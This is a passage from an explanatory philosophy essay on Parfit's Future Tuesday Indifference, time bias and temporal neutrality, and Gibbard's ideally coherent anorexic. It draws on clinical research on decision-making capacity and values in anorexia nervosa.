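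This resembles a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone poorer with nothing gained. In the example that opens *Money-Pump Arguments*, a professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a dean charges a bribe for each exchange. The professor has all three preferences at the same time, so the dean could collect every bribe without waiting for them to change. The Tuesday man's preferences don't form a circle on any single day, so the trader has to wait until they change at midnight.

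### Does the reversal make him incoherent?

Parfit's man is rational by one common standard. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) notes that economists call people rational if their preferences are complete and transitive (along with a technical condition) and they choose what they most prefer. The man meets that standard on both Monday and Tuesday. On this view, disagreeing with your future self is no more irrational than disagreeing with someone else.

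That standard may be too weak, since it seems bad to pay twice for nothing. But the Tuesday man pays twice only if he fails to look ahead. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, saw nothing "patently irrational" in a person who is in conflict with himself over time, provided that he takes the conflict into account. If the Tuesday man expects the trader's second offer, he can see on Monday that the first fee will buy him nothing, and he will refuse to pay it.

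Strotz also described a second strategy, binding oneself in advance. If the man could make the Tuesday appointment irrevocable, he would pay to do so on Monday. The trader could then sell him nothing more, but he would still undergo ten times as much pain as he needed to. So protecting himself against exploitation would not make his choice look more sensible.

Podgorski raises further doubts about arguments of this kind, mostly in discussing people who care less about the distant future. One is that the arguments seem to imply that every change in preferences is irrational. Someone who cares most about his career when young and about his family later could also pay to arrange something and pay again to undo it, and we don't usually call him irrational. Another doubt, which Podgorski credits to Levi and Hedden, is that the victim never controls both decisions at once. On Monday the Tuesday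 man would like to accept the first offer and refuse the second, but he can't make Tuesday's decision in advance.

The parent who used to be ambitious has changed his values and can dismiss the old ones as youthful folly. The Tuesday man, by contrast, follows one rule all week, which is to ignore Tuesdays until they come, and that rule produces both of his rankings. Podgorski sketches an argument that could use this difference. Perhaps having such an attitude now commits you to endorsing it in your future self, and it is irrational to endorse a set of preferences that would let someone exploit you. If so, the man would already be irrational on Monday.

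Podgorski recognizes that it is difficult to say what "endorsing" means. It can't mean wanting to have the attitude later. On Monday the man does not want to start caring about his pain when Tuesday morning comes, because he will then cancel the operation he prefers. He also doesn't seem incoherent by Worsnip's test, which is whether someone who clearly sees all his current attitudes would feel pressure to give one up. On Monday he only predicts that he will mind the pain on Tuesday, and he can predict this without minding it yet.

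### Removing the reversal

Even if reversing one's preferences is incoherent, that can't be all that is wrong with the man, because a small change to the case removes the reversal. Suppose he gives Tuesday pain a weight of zero at all times, including on Tuesdays. The Tuesday row of the table is now 0, 1 and 3, the same as Monday's, and he ranks the Tuesday operation first on both days. The trader can still charge him on Monday for moving the appointment to Tuesday. But on Tuesday morning he won't pay to move it back, and he would refuse even if the change were free.

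Strotz explained why weights of this kind are stable. The weight he gives to the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26 might depend on how far away that date is, or on its being his birthday. If it depends only on the birthday, it won't change as the date approaches. Parfit's man reverses his preferences because his weights depend both on the day of the week and on whether the day is still to come, while the altered man's weights depend only on the day of the week.

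Podgorski separates the two features with a similar character called Garfield, who especially hates pain on Mondays. Garfield would rather have an operation without anesthetic on a Tuesday than with anesthetic on a Monday. His preference is the same whether the day is past, present or future. If he learned that he had been badly hurt as a child, he would be glad to hear that it happened on a Tuesday and not a Monday. Nobody can exploit him by waiting for the day to change. Podgorski still finds Garfield's attitude intuitively defective.

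The altered Tuesday man seems no more sensible than the original. He accepts 10 units of pain to avoid 1, and he will never wish that he had chosen differently. This assumes that pain he doesn't mind even while he is feeling it can still amount to 10 units. Street later questioned that assumption when she distinguished the two versions of the man, and Chappell proposed a third version in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Calling the man inconsistent for treating like pains differently assumes that the day of the week doesn't matter, and he thinks it does. Sullivan calls the ban on arbitrary preferences an elementary requirement of consistency, and Podgorski replies that this misdescribes the ban. Preferring apples to oranges for no reason may be a fault, but it is a different fault from preferring apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples.

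Sobel's procedural suggestion counts against Parfit's original man, because on Tuesday he will care very much about the pain, but not against the altered man, who won't mind it when it comes. A subjectivist who wants to call both men irrational needs another standard, and one that refers to how bad the pain is would be substantive.

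## 1984 to today: does rationality require equal concern for all times?

Parfit condemned the Tuesday man because he thought the day of the week was an arbitrary reason to care less about pain. But ordinary people also care about when their pains happen. They put off going to the dentist, and afterwards they are glad it is over. If these attitudes are arbitrary too, most of us make a milder version of the Tuesday man's mistake.

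Temporal neutrality is the requirement to give equal weight to equal goods and harms in one's life whenever they occur. People commonly depart from it in two ways. Near bias is caring less about pleasures and pains the further off they are. Future bias is preferring one's pains to be in the past and pleasures to be in the future.

### Sidgwick's principle and near bias

Sidgwick held that the "mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is no reasonable ground for caring more about one moment's experience than another's. He thought this meant, in practice, not preferring a smaller present good to a greater future one. Rawls accepted this principle, as Scheffler notes in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, though he disagreed with Sidgwick about many other things.

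Neutrality only forbids caring about where an experience lies in relation to the present. You can still prefer dinner tonight to a voucher for next year because the restaurant might close in the meantime. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, adds that a neutral person can care about the order of events, and think it better to begin in disgrace and end in honor than the reverse.

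Sidgwick treated the principle as self-evident. Plato's Socrates had illustrated it by comparing choice to weighing near and distant pleasures on the same scale. He said that distant pleasures only look smaller, as distant objects do. This is a good criticism of people who misjudge how much they will enjoy something later, but it doesn't apply to someone who judges the amount correctly and still cares less about later pleasures.

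Parfit, Jeff McMahan and Richard Pettigrew have defended something like near bias on other grounds. Your memories, values and character connect you more closely to yourself next week than to yourself in forty years, so perhaps you may care less about the more distant self. Podgorski replies with a case in which Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that will remove his memories and change his personality for a day. The operation will take one hour if he has it before the pill, and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. Jekyll should obviously choose the one hour, but if weak connections justified much less concern, he could reasonably choose the two.

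Some near-biased people also reverse their preferences as time passes. Suppose that on Monday a woman cares half as much about pleasure on Tuesday as about pleasure now, and a third as much about pleasure on Wednesday. She prefers ten units of pleasure on Wednesday, which count for about 3.3, to six units on Tuesday, which count for 3. If she has the same attitude to delay on Tuesday, the six units count for 6 and the ten for only 5, so she then prefers the six.

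She would not reverse if her concern halved with each day of delay. On Monday, the six units would count for 3 and the ten for 2.5. On Tuesday, they would count for 6 and 5. Each passing day doubles both numbers, so their order never changes. Economists call this exponential discounting, and a trader cannot exploit it by waiting for her to change her mind. But someone with stable preferences need not be neutral between times, and can be very imprudent. A pain ten days away counts for 1/1,024 of its size, so she would accept 1,000 units of pain in ten days' time to avoid a single unit today.

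### The hospital case

In Dougherty's version of Parfit's best-known case about future bias, you wake up in a hospital with amnesia, and a nurse tells you that the staff have mixed up the records. Either you had a painful four-hour operation yesterday, or you will have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people would hope that they had already had the four-hour operation.

You can't act on this hope, since nothing you do now will change which patient you are. But your relief on hearing that the operation was yesterday would show that you preferred a life with three more hours of pain. A temporally neutral patient would be disappointed by the same news.

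David Brink, who defends neutrality, suggests that the case is misleading because dreading pain is itself painful, which gives even a neutral patient some reason to want the operation to be over. But dread would explain the whole preference only if a day of it were as bad as three hours of surgery, and people don't seem to be making that calculation. Podgorski thinks that, according to common sense, future bias is *required* and not merely permitted, since it would be bizarre for the patient to be indifferent on learning that the surgery was still to come, let alone glad.

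### From a ban on arbitrary preferences to neutrality

Many philosophers have criticized near bias while accepting future bias. Greene and Sullivan (2015), in *Against Time Bias*, argue that this combination is untenable, and that anyone who rejects near bias should accept complete neutrality. Podgorski adapts the argument from arbitrariness from Sullivan's later book. Applied to future bias, it runs:

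1. What a rational agent prefers at any one time does not depend on arbitrary differences.
2. Whether an experience is past or future is an arbitrary difference.
3. What a future-biased agent prefers does depend on this difference.
4. So future bias is irrational.

Replacing "past or future" with "soon or in the distant future" gives the argument against near bias, and replacing it with "on a Tuesday or on another day" gives the argument against the Tuesday man. Followers of Hume reject the first premise, and therefore all these arguments. Someone who wants to condemn the Tuesday man but not the hospital patient has to keep the first premise and deny the version of the second about past and future.

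It is surprisingly hard to say why the difference between past and future should matter. One suggestion is that we can control the future but not the past. But we also prefer to have pleasures ahead of us even when we cannot control them, and the patient cannot control either operation.

Another suggestion is that time really passes, which makes the past different. Podgorski points out that the usual theories of passage don't help. If only the present exists, past and future pains are equally unreal. If the past and present exist but the future does not, yesterday's pain is more real than tomorrow's, which is the opposite of what the suggestion needs. A theory on which the future exists and the past doesn't would fit better, but almost nobody holds it.

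Podgorski also describes a patient who can have a one-hour operation tomorrow or travel by time machine to the Middle Ages for a two-hour one. The medieval operation would put her pain in the past, but that seems a terrible reason to choose it. People apparently care about what they have yet to live through, whatever its date. Todd Karhu tries to explain this by noting that our future experiences, unlike our past ones, depend on our present mental states. Podgorski doubts that this dependence gives us more reason to care, because a teacher influences her students' beliefs, as her own teachers influenced hers, yet she has no more reason to care about her students than about her teachers.

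The best reply to Greene and Sullivan is that a difference can matter even if nobody can explain why. We can't say much about why agony is worth avoiding either, beyond describing what it is like. Someone might hold that future pain simply deserves more concern than past pain. Podgorski objects that this leaves future bias with no support except intuition. That is true, but Parfit also had only intuition to support his claim that it doesn't matter whether pain falls on a Tuesday.

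Greene and Sullivan's second argument relies on regret. Jack wins a free dinner and can have it on any night this week. If he is future-biased, he will regret choosing any night except the last, because once the dinner is over he will wish it were still ahead. So if he may rationally avoid choices he knows he will regret, he may put the dinner off until the last night, even if it will be worse by then. Podgorski answers that Jack would regret choosing a worse dinner as soon as he had chosen it, since at that point both dinners are in the future. If the dinners are equally good, waiting is not obviously irrational.

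### Dougherty's pain pump

Dougherty (2011) argues in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* that future bias can lead people to harm themselves for no benefit. His example requires someone who is also averse to risk. Faced with a fifty-fifty gamble, this person will always accept a slightly worse average result to narrow the gap between good and bad outcomes, much as people do when they buy fire insurance from a company that expects to profit.

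The patient enters the hospital on Monday. There is an even chance that she will have the early course of surgery, which is four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or the late course, which is three painful hours on Thursday. She will have amnesia after any operation. The hospital offers her two pills:

1. On Monday she can take a pill that removes 29 minutes of Thursday's pain if she is on the early course, and adds 31 minutes if she is on the late course.
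2. On Wednesday she can take a pill that adds 30 minutes of Thursday's pain if she is on the early course, and removes 30 minutes if she is on the late course.

The table gives the minutes of pain she considers on each day, assuming for simplicity that by Wednesday she doesn't care about past pain at all.

| What she considers | Early course | Late course | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: all her pain, with no pills | 300 | 180 | 120 | 240 |
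| Monday: all her pain, with the first pill | 271 | 211 | 60 | 241 |
| Wednesday: pain still to come, with the first pill | 31 | 211 | 180 | 121 |
| Wednesday: pain still to come, with both pills | 61 | 181 | 120 | 121 |

On Monday the early course is the worse outcome. The first pill halves the gap between the two courses but adds one minute of pain on average, and we can suppose she accepts that. By Wednesday the four-hour operation is either over or was never going to happen, so the late course has become the worse outcome. The second pill narrows the gap without adding any pain on average, and she takes it. With both pills she gets 301 minutes of pain on the early course or 181 on the late one, which in either case is one minute more than if she had refused both.

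The Tuesday man could protect himself from a trader by looking ahead, but looking ahead doesn't help this patient. The first pill reduces the gap by 60 minutes whether she expects to refuse the second (from 120 to 60) or take it (from 180 to 120). On Wednesday, too, she prefers to take the second pill whether or not she took the first. Unless she binds herself on Monday to refuse the second pill, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with herself, in which making the best choice each day leads to a result that is worse by the standards of both days.

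Dougherty concludes, with some hesitation, that future bias is irrational. He recognizes that one could instead hold that risk aversion is irrational, that only the combination of the two is, or that being open to this kind of loss isn't irrational.

The best reply seems to be that future bias and risk aversion are irrational in combination, even if neither is irrational alone. Circular preferences, too, can be unobjectionable one by one and irrational together. Dougherty worries that this reply is ad hoc, since we have no intuition that future bias and risk aversion clash. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* answers that his own example explains the clash, just as money pumps explain what is wrong with circular preferences. The paper also questions risk aversion about pain. Insurance makes sense partly because losing a dollar hurts more when you have few left, whereas each minute of the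 surgery is equally bad.

Dougherty's 2015 argument does not involve risk. Its example is Victoria, who cares one-fifth as much about past pleasures as about future ones. She eats at a restaurant where guests pay whatever the meal is worth to them. Beforehand she would pay $50 for 50 minutes of pleasure, but afterwards she leaves $10. Dougherty thinks she should settle on one price. But if she values a minute of pleasure at a dollar whether it is past or future, and her preferences are transitive, she must be indifferent between a past minute and a future one, so she is no longer future-biased.

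A future-biased person can answer this argument by rejecting the demand for a single price. Alternatively, Victoria could accept that $50 is a fair payment for a meal like that, whenever she pays, and still wish the meal were ahead of her. The amount she thinks she should pay may differ from what she would now give up to have had the meal.

### Time-slice rationality

Dougherty assumes that a person's attitudes on Monday and Wednesday ought to fit together. Brian Hedden denies this. He defends time-slice rationality, where a "time-slice" is a person at a single moment. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans* identifies two central claims in Hedden's view. The first, Synchronicity, is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The second, Impartiality, is roughly that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's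 attitudes.

Podgorski describes two of Hedden's arguments. The first starts from the common idea that what is rational for you depends on your perspective. Hedden thinks this should mean your present perspective, because the mere fact that a past or future state of mind is yours gives you no more access to it than to a stranger's. The second argument concerns personal identity. Philosophers disagree about whether you would survive if a machine scanned your body, destroyed it and built an exact copy elsewhere. Hedden thinks we don't need to settle that question to tell whether the person who enters and the person who leaves are each being rational. We would need to settle it if rationality required their preferences to match only when they were the same person.

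On this view, the hospital patient makes no mistake. Her choices on Monday and Wednesday are each rational given her attitudes that day. The extra minute of pain is unfortunate in the same way as a bad outcome for two people who fail to cooperate.

Dougherty finds it implausible to treat one person's time-slices as separate agents. He also thinks future bias differs from an ordinary change of mind, because a future-biased person approves of her attitudes on both days. That difference seems real, but Hedden can reply that if such a person approves of both, any fault must lie in what she approves of now.

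Time-slice rationality implies that the Tuesday man does nothing wrong by changing his preferences at midnight, because Synchronicity rules out any complaint about the reversal. On Monday he knows that he will mind the pain on Tuesday, but by Impartiality that is like knowing that somebody else will mind it. His preference on Monday is still open to criticism, because the ban on arbitrary preferences applies at any given time. A follower of Hedden could therefore agree with Parfit that ignoring Tuesday's agony on Monday is irrational, or agree with Hume that it isn't.

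### Experiments on time bias

Psychologists have studied how common these attitudes are. Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008), in *A Wrinkle in Time*, asked people about fair compensation for past and future events. In one study, described in iCog's *Is the future more valuable than the past?*, people wanted more compensation for five hours of future data entry than for the same work in the past. The difference appeared when separate groups judged the past and the future, but disappeared when the same people judged both. The researchers took this to suggest that participants considered the difference irrational. They also found that people felt more strongly about future events, which helped to explain the result.

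Those studies measure bias indirectly, through money, but other researchers asked people directly when they would prefer a pain to occur. According to *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?*, Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton found that about 85% of participants in a 2021 study and 62% in a 2022 study were future-biased about events such as pains. In *Future bias in action* (2020), Latham, Miller, Norton and colleagues found rates between roughly 40% and 83%, depending on the scenario.

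Brink objected that future bias is arbitrary even by its own standards, because it covers only pleasure and pain and doesn't extend to other people who are far away. The bias turned out to be less selective than he supposed. Greene and colleagues found it for other kinds of events too. Wheeler, in a dissertation on time-biased preferences, found that people prefer pain to be past for others as well as for themselves, though less strongly when the other person is more distant. Participants would also accept additional past pain to avoid future pain, as Parfit expected.

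*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* also reports a test of Dougherty's example on 100 philosophy undergraduates. The researchers excluded 25 who failed comprehension questions. Of the 75 who remained, 69 initially preferred the late course. Thirty-seven students took the first pill, 34 took the second, and 19 (25.3%) took both, which guaranteed them an extra minute of pain. The researchers found no association between taking the first pill and taking the second.

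They treated taking the second pill as a sign of future bias, but it is an imperfect one. That pill doesn't change the average amount of future pain, so a future-biased student who doesn't mind risk has no reason to take it. The 37 students who had shown an aversion to risk by taking the first pill are more informative, and 19 of them took the second. The scenario is also complicated, so some students may have been confused even though they passed the checks.

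More recent work looks for the causes of these attitudes. A review by Leaf Van Boven, Eugene Caruso and Sam Maglio, summarized by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), traces differences in how people think about the past and future to their assumptions about the nature of time. *The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting* reports six studies with 1,077 participants in total. People generally discount gains more than losses, and in these studies the difference was larger for future events than for past ones. The researchers linked this to differences between the emotions of anticipating and remembering.

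None of this shows directly whether time bias is rational. Podgorski allows that a nearly universal attitude might deserve some presumption in its favor, but he notes that the experiments measured people's biases, not their opinions about whether those biases are rational. Smokers can prefer to smoke and still think it foolish. The compensation studies come closest to measuring such opinions, since people stopped treating the past and future cases differently once they compared them. But comparison evidently doesn't make everyone neutral, since surveys about pain usually put the past and future options side by side, and most participants still prefer the pain to be past.

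Popularity is an even worse guide to whether indifference to future Tuesdays is rational. Hardly anyone wants to count blades of grass, but that doesn't make Rawls's grass counter irrational. And if everyone stopped caring about future Tuesdays, operations on Tuesdays would hurt just as much as before, so Parfit would have the same objection.

### Condemning the Tuesday man without full neutrality

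One can consistently condemn the Tuesday man and accept future bias. The ban on arbitrary preferences doesn't specify which differences are arbitrary, so one can hold that the day of the week is arbitrary and that the difference between past and future isn't. Greene and Sullivan's argument is a serious problem for people who call a difference arbitrary whenever nobody can explain why it matters, because nobody has a good explanation of why the past should matter less. It is much less serious for someone who relies on intuition in both cases, as Parfit did with Tuesdays. Near bias is harder to defend by intuition, since many people feel on reflection that they should care more about their distant future than they do.

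Sobel's suggestion that we should care now about what we will care about later also does not require full neutrality between times. It counts against near bias and Parfit's original Tuesday man, but not against the patient who is glad that her surgery is over, because she will not go through it again.

Anyone who condemns the altered Tuesday man as well has to claim that agony on a Tuesday is just as worth avoiding as agony on any other day. This is weaker than temporal neutrality, because it leaves open how much past pain should matter. But it is still a substantive claim, so a subjectivist can't rely on it.

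## 1990 to today: the ideally coherent anorexic, and distorted values versus distorted beliefs

Parfit thought the Tuesday man was irrational because agony is worth avoiding on any day, whatever anyone wants. Allan Gibbard showed in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) how someone who doesn't believe in such facts could still call a coherent agent irrational. His example was an ideally coherent anorexic, a woman who would rather starve to death than have a fuller figure. She sees her body accurately, she knows she will die and what she will miss, and none of her attitudes conflict.

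The ideally coherent anorexic has to care about her figure for its own sake, and more than she cares about staying alive. If she instead wanted to be slim for as long as possible, even Hume could fault her judgment, because starving to death would also end her time being slim.

Anorexia nervosa is also a real and sometimes fatal illness in which people severely restrict what they eat and intensely fear gaining weight. Although Gibbard's example was not a claim about patients, doctors and judges face a similar problem when a patient refuses treatment. They have to decide whether she misunderstands her situation or understands it and has disturbing values.

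### Against defining "rational" by full information

Gibbard was arguing against the kind of definition that Brandt, his older colleague at the University of Michigan, had proposed. On a simple version, calling an act rational means that the agent would choose it if she vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. Suppose two of the woman's friends agree that she would still choose to starve under those conditions. One concludes that starving is rational for her, and the other says it is irrational. If the definition were correct, the second friend would be contradicting himself, like someone who calls a man a married bachelor. But he doesn't seem to be misusing the word. The friends understand each other and agree about what she would choose with full information, so they must be disagreeing about something else.

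G. E. Moore argued in much the same way in 1903 that "good" can't mean "pleasant", and both arguments face the same objection. A definition can be correct without being obvious, so the second friend may be confused in a way that is hard to notice. Brandt could also reply that he was proposing a new use for the word, not reporting the old one. But if everyone adopted Brandt's use, the friends would still disagree about whether the woman should starve, and they would need another word to say so.

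Gibbard's argument is about what the word "rational" means, so it doesn't refute Grounding. Someone could accept everything he says about the word and still believe that people have reason to do whatever they would want with full information, and therefore that the woman has a reason to starve.

### How norm-expressivism condemns her

Gibbard called his account norm-expressivism, and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, identifies it as the claim that ties the book together. On this account, to call an act rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it, and to call it irrational is to express acceptance of norms that forbid it. Expressing acceptance is different from reporting it. A man who says it's raining expresses his belief about the weather, but he is talking about the weather, not himself. Similarly, when we call the woman irrational, we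 are talking about her, not about which norms we accept.

The table shows what two simple norms imply about her.

| | Norm A: do what you would want with full information | Norm B: never give up your life for your figure |
|---|---|---|
| With full information, she would choose to starve | Starving is rational | Starving is irrational |
| With full information, she would choose to eat | Starving is irrational | Starving is irrational |

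Her two friends agree that the top row describes her. They disagree because one accepts Norm A and the other accepts Norm B.

Gibbard represented the content of a normative judgment as a set of combinations like these. Strictly, each combination pairs a possible world, which settles every fact, with a complete system of norms, which settles what to do in every situation. Judging that it is irrational for her to starve rules out the top-left combination. Someone who believes the top row and accepts Norm B has ruled out every combination except the top right, and so is committed to calling her irrational, just as someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument is committed to its conclusion. This is how Gibbard explained why normative judgments can contradict and follow from each other even if they don't describe facts.

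We can accept Norm B, which forbids what the woman does, even if her attitudes are perfectly consistent. We can also think that Norm B applies to her whether or not she accepts it. This makes our judgment different from a matter of taste, since few people who dislike coffee think that those who love it are making a mistake.

However, if the woman accepts norms that require her to starve, she can call us irrational for telling her to eat, and she would be using the word as correctly as we do. Gibbard thought that a person who calls her irrational is also demanding that she accept norms that forbid starving. She can coherently refuse, because none of her own norms gives her grounds to comply.

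Gibbard's norm-expressivism lets people who find the ideally coherent anorexic irrational say so and mean it, without relying on Parfit's realism or on the hidden contradiction that a Kantian would look for. A realist like Parfit will also want a fact that makes one side right, but that fact would not help to persuade her, since she would deny that it exists. Street later accepted such agents as rational, and Gibbard later imagined a coherent Caligula.

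### What a patient like her would have to be like

Four hypothetical women refuse to eat enough. The first believes she is much larger than she is. The second can list the dangers but doesn't think they apply to her. The third wants to be thin, but also wants friends and a career, which she is losing because of her thinness. The fourth sees her body and prospects accurately, has no such conflict, and values being thin more than staying alive.

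Only the last woman resembles Gibbard's ideally coherent anorexic. Idealization would change something about each of the others, but it wouldn't necessarily make any of them want to eat. Real patients can also have several of these problems at once, which makes it hard to tell what a study has measured.

### False beliefs about the body

Researchers commonly use an interview called the Brown Assessment of Beliefs Scale to measure how firmly patients hold beliefs about their bodies. The interviewer and the patient agree on her main belief related to the illness, for example that she is too fat. The interviewer then rates six features of the belief from 0 to 4, including how convinced she is, whether she ever tries to disprove it, and whether she thinks it has a psychological cause. Barton, Aouad and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing delusional beliefs from overvalued ideas in Anorexia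 Nervosa*, classed beliefs with a total score of 18 or more as delusional and those scoring 13 to 17 as overvalued ideas, which people hold firmly but can doubt a little when challenged.

Barton and colleagues used this scale or a similar one with 21 inpatients in Sydney, after excluding people with a history of psychosis. Five patients had delusional beliefs, ten had overvalued ideas and six had fair or good insight. Other studies give similar proportions. *The association between disordered eating and psychosis in clinical and non-clinical populations* (Drymonitou, McCulloch and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, found that between 10% and 28.2% of patients with eating disorders held body-image beliefs that scored as delusional on the scale. *Assessing belief-related insight in eating disorders* (Carbone, Aloi and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer meta-analysis that found up to 30% for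 anorexia. Its own sample of 140 Italian patients included 39 with restrictive anorexia, who scored 15.2 on average, in the middle of Barton's range for overvalued ideas.

A patient whose false belief resists all evidence is not fully informed, so she isn't a real example of Gibbard's woman. Most patients in these studies were not delusional, but their beliefs may still have been inaccurate.

It is also unclear how much the beliefs explain. If patients restricted their eating mainly because they held a false belief, the most convinced patients should restrict the most. Carbone and colleagues found almost no correlation between conviction and dietary restraint (0.001, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This is weak evidence, because most of their patients had eating disorders other than anorexia, but it doesn't support the idea that correcting the belief would change the behavior.

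The scale also doesn't separate beliefs from values very well. Mehler, in *Anorexia Nervosa*, summarizes a study that classified the main beliefs of women in a medical stabilization program. The beliefs concerned body image in 64% of cases, food in 30%, morality in 10% and control in 6%. A measurement can show a woman that she is wrong about her size, but not that she is wrong to believe eating would make her a bad person. A high conviction score for that second belief may only show how firmly she holds a value.

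### Knowing the facts but not applying them

According to *First, do no harm*, some patients can often list the risks and benefits of a treatment without appreciating how these apply to them. Clinicians divide mental capacity, the ability to make one's own decisions about treatment, into four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating how it applies to oneself, reasoning with it and communicating a choice. A standard interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, rates all four.

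Elzakkers and colleagues (2016), in *Mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa*, studied 70 adult women with severe anorexia. Experienced psychiatrists judged that about a third of them had diminished capacity. These women tended to weigh less, to have had treatment before and to function less well socially. They also had a poorer appreciation of their illness and treatment, and more trouble switching between rules in psychological tests.

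The psychiatrists and the standard interview often disagreed about which women had diminished capacity, though their totals were nearly identical. Yager, Gaudiani and Treem (2022), in *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, give 24 by the psychiatrists' judgment and 25 by the interview. *Assessment of mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2018) gives the agreement between the two methods as 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So "a third" is a reasonable estimate of how often clinicians doubt a severely ill patient's capacity, but the assessments behind it don't reliably identify which patients lack capacity.

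Malnutrition affects thinking, but some of these problems persisted even when patients gained weight. Elzakkers's team assessed 56 of the women again after one year and 50 after two, according to *Alexithymia and Treatment Outcome in Anorexia Nervosa*. In a later paper, *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, van Elburg, Danner and colleagues (2021), including some of the same researchers, report that women who began with diminished capacity still made worse decisions in tests two years later, even after the researchers adjusted for weight and depression. Their appreciation also remained lower, even when they gained weight.

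Poor appreciation would distinguish these women from Gibbard's ideally coherent anorexic if it meant failing to believe that the dangers were real for them. But van Elburg and colleagues define appreciation as the value that patients assign to things such as their illness or the proposed treatment, and then illustrate it with beliefs like "This risk applies to me". A patient's low rating could therefore reflect either a false belief that she will survive, which good information should correct, or an unusual value, if she knows that she may die and doesn't much mind. Unless researchers separate the two, the rating can't show whether she would keep her preference if she were fully informed.

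### Values that conflict

The best evidence that reflection might change what patients want comes from asking them what else they care about. Mulkerrin, Bamford and Serpell (2016), in *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, interviewed eight women receiving treatment in London. All eight said the illness expressed principles they held, such as discipline, hard work and self-control. But seven also described it as sabotaging other things they valued. One woman said she let food and thinness get in the way of her great creative passion, and wondered whether she could really love it as much as she claimed. Another said she no longer knew what she valued.

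These women seem to value thinness partly as proof of discipline or control, and they can be wrong about whether it proves that. All eight described paradoxes of this kind, and one said she was so much in control that she was out of control. If she wants to be thin because she wants to be in control, clear reflection could weaken her desire for thinness without any appeal to a substantive standard.

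Values can conflict without being incoherent, since someone can love both her work and her children without having time for both. The woman with the creative passion seems to feel pressure to give something up, which is Worsnip's sign of incoherence. But she was beginning to doubt the passion, not the thinness. Coherence requires her to resolve the conflict but doesn't specify how, and if she gave up everything that competed with being thin, she would become more like Gibbard's woman. However, five of the eight described their other values as a source of hope for recovery, so they may well have felt pressure to give up the pursuit of thinness instead.

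This study was small, and the interviewers asked directly about conflicts, which may have led the women to look for them. All the women were also in contact with an eating disorder service, and someone without any conflict would presumably be less likely to seek help.

Some patients act against their own values. Van Elburg and colleagues describe a fictional patient, Emma, who has been ill for 24 years. She doesn't want to die, but she can't make herself eat differently, which the researchers call "want but cannot". Gibbard's distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip helps describe such cases. His example was Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which many volunteers obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Gibbard thought they accepted a norm against hurting the stranger but were in the grip of a norm of cooperation.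 Similarly, Emma may be in the grip of a norm of thinness that she doesn't accept, whereas Gibbard's ideally coherent anorexic does accept hers.

### A stable value placed on thinness above life

The closest match to Gibbard's woman comes from interviews that Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart published in the early 2000s. In one part of their work, summarized in Takimoto's *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* (2022), ten adolescents who had been severely ill showed no problems on the standard capacity interview. (A later study of 35 adolescents did find mild problems with reasoning.) But the patients also described changes in what they cared about. Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, quote the team's list of these changes, which includes "devaluation of other aspects of life" and coming to see the illness as part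 of who they are. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* notes that such research suggests being thin can become more important to a patient than life.

So a patient can pass the standard test and still rank thinness above life. This gives some support to the idea that the problem isn't always false beliefs. But ten young people are too few to show how common this is, and the standard interview is much less demanding than ideal reflection. It tests whether a patient can reason about a treatment, not whether all her values fit together.

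People who recover often stop valuing thinness so highly, and some clinicians say that patients they treated against their will are often grateful later. Yager and colleagues object that doctors remember the grateful patients and overlook those whom compulsory treatment failed or harmed. Even if nearly everyone were grateful, this wouldn't show that the value fails to survive reflection, because eating and treatment might have changed it by some other means. Illness can also change what a person cares about, so we need some standard besides the fact that a change happened to decide whether it was an improvement.

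Parfit's version of ideal deliberation excludes distorting influences, and a theorist could say that starvation is one. There is a good procedural case for this. One woman whom Mulkerrin and colleagues interviewed said it was hard to think coherently at a low weight, and that she turned back to anorexia for clarity. The researchers also note that starvation produced similar psychological effects in healthy volunteers. An idealized patient would therefore have to reflect while well nourished, and many patients might then want something different. But Gibbard's woman could do all her reflecting before she began to starve. A theorist who called her reflection distorted only because of what she concluded would be applying a substantive standard.

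### The dispute over "pathological values"

Doctors have to make decisions before this question is settled. In most cases they must respect the choice of an adult who has capacity to refuse treatment, however unwise it seems. Tests of capacity are therefore supposed to be value-neutral, assessing how a patient decides rather than what she decides. They resemble the procedural standards that subjectivists use, and they have the same difficulty with a coherent agent who wants something terrible.

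Tan's group argued that such tests miss how anorexia can impair a decision by changing the patient's values. Takimoto defines these pathological values as values that the illness causes, that recovery can change, and that affect the ability to think rationally. Unlike a substantive standard, this one doesn't count against every preference for thinness over life. If two women had that preference, one because she was ill and the other for aesthetic reasons she had held since long before she stopped eating, the standard would count against only the first woman's preference.

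It's not obvious why a value's cause should matter so much. Many values have causes that people didn't choose, and we don't usually discount them for that reason. A defender could say that the illness replaces the patient's own values with foreign ones. This is plausible when an adult with settled interests falls ill and abandons them, but harder to apply to people who became ill as children. One of Mulkerrin's interviewees was 30 and had been ill for 22 years, so she had no adult values from before the illness to compare with her current ones.

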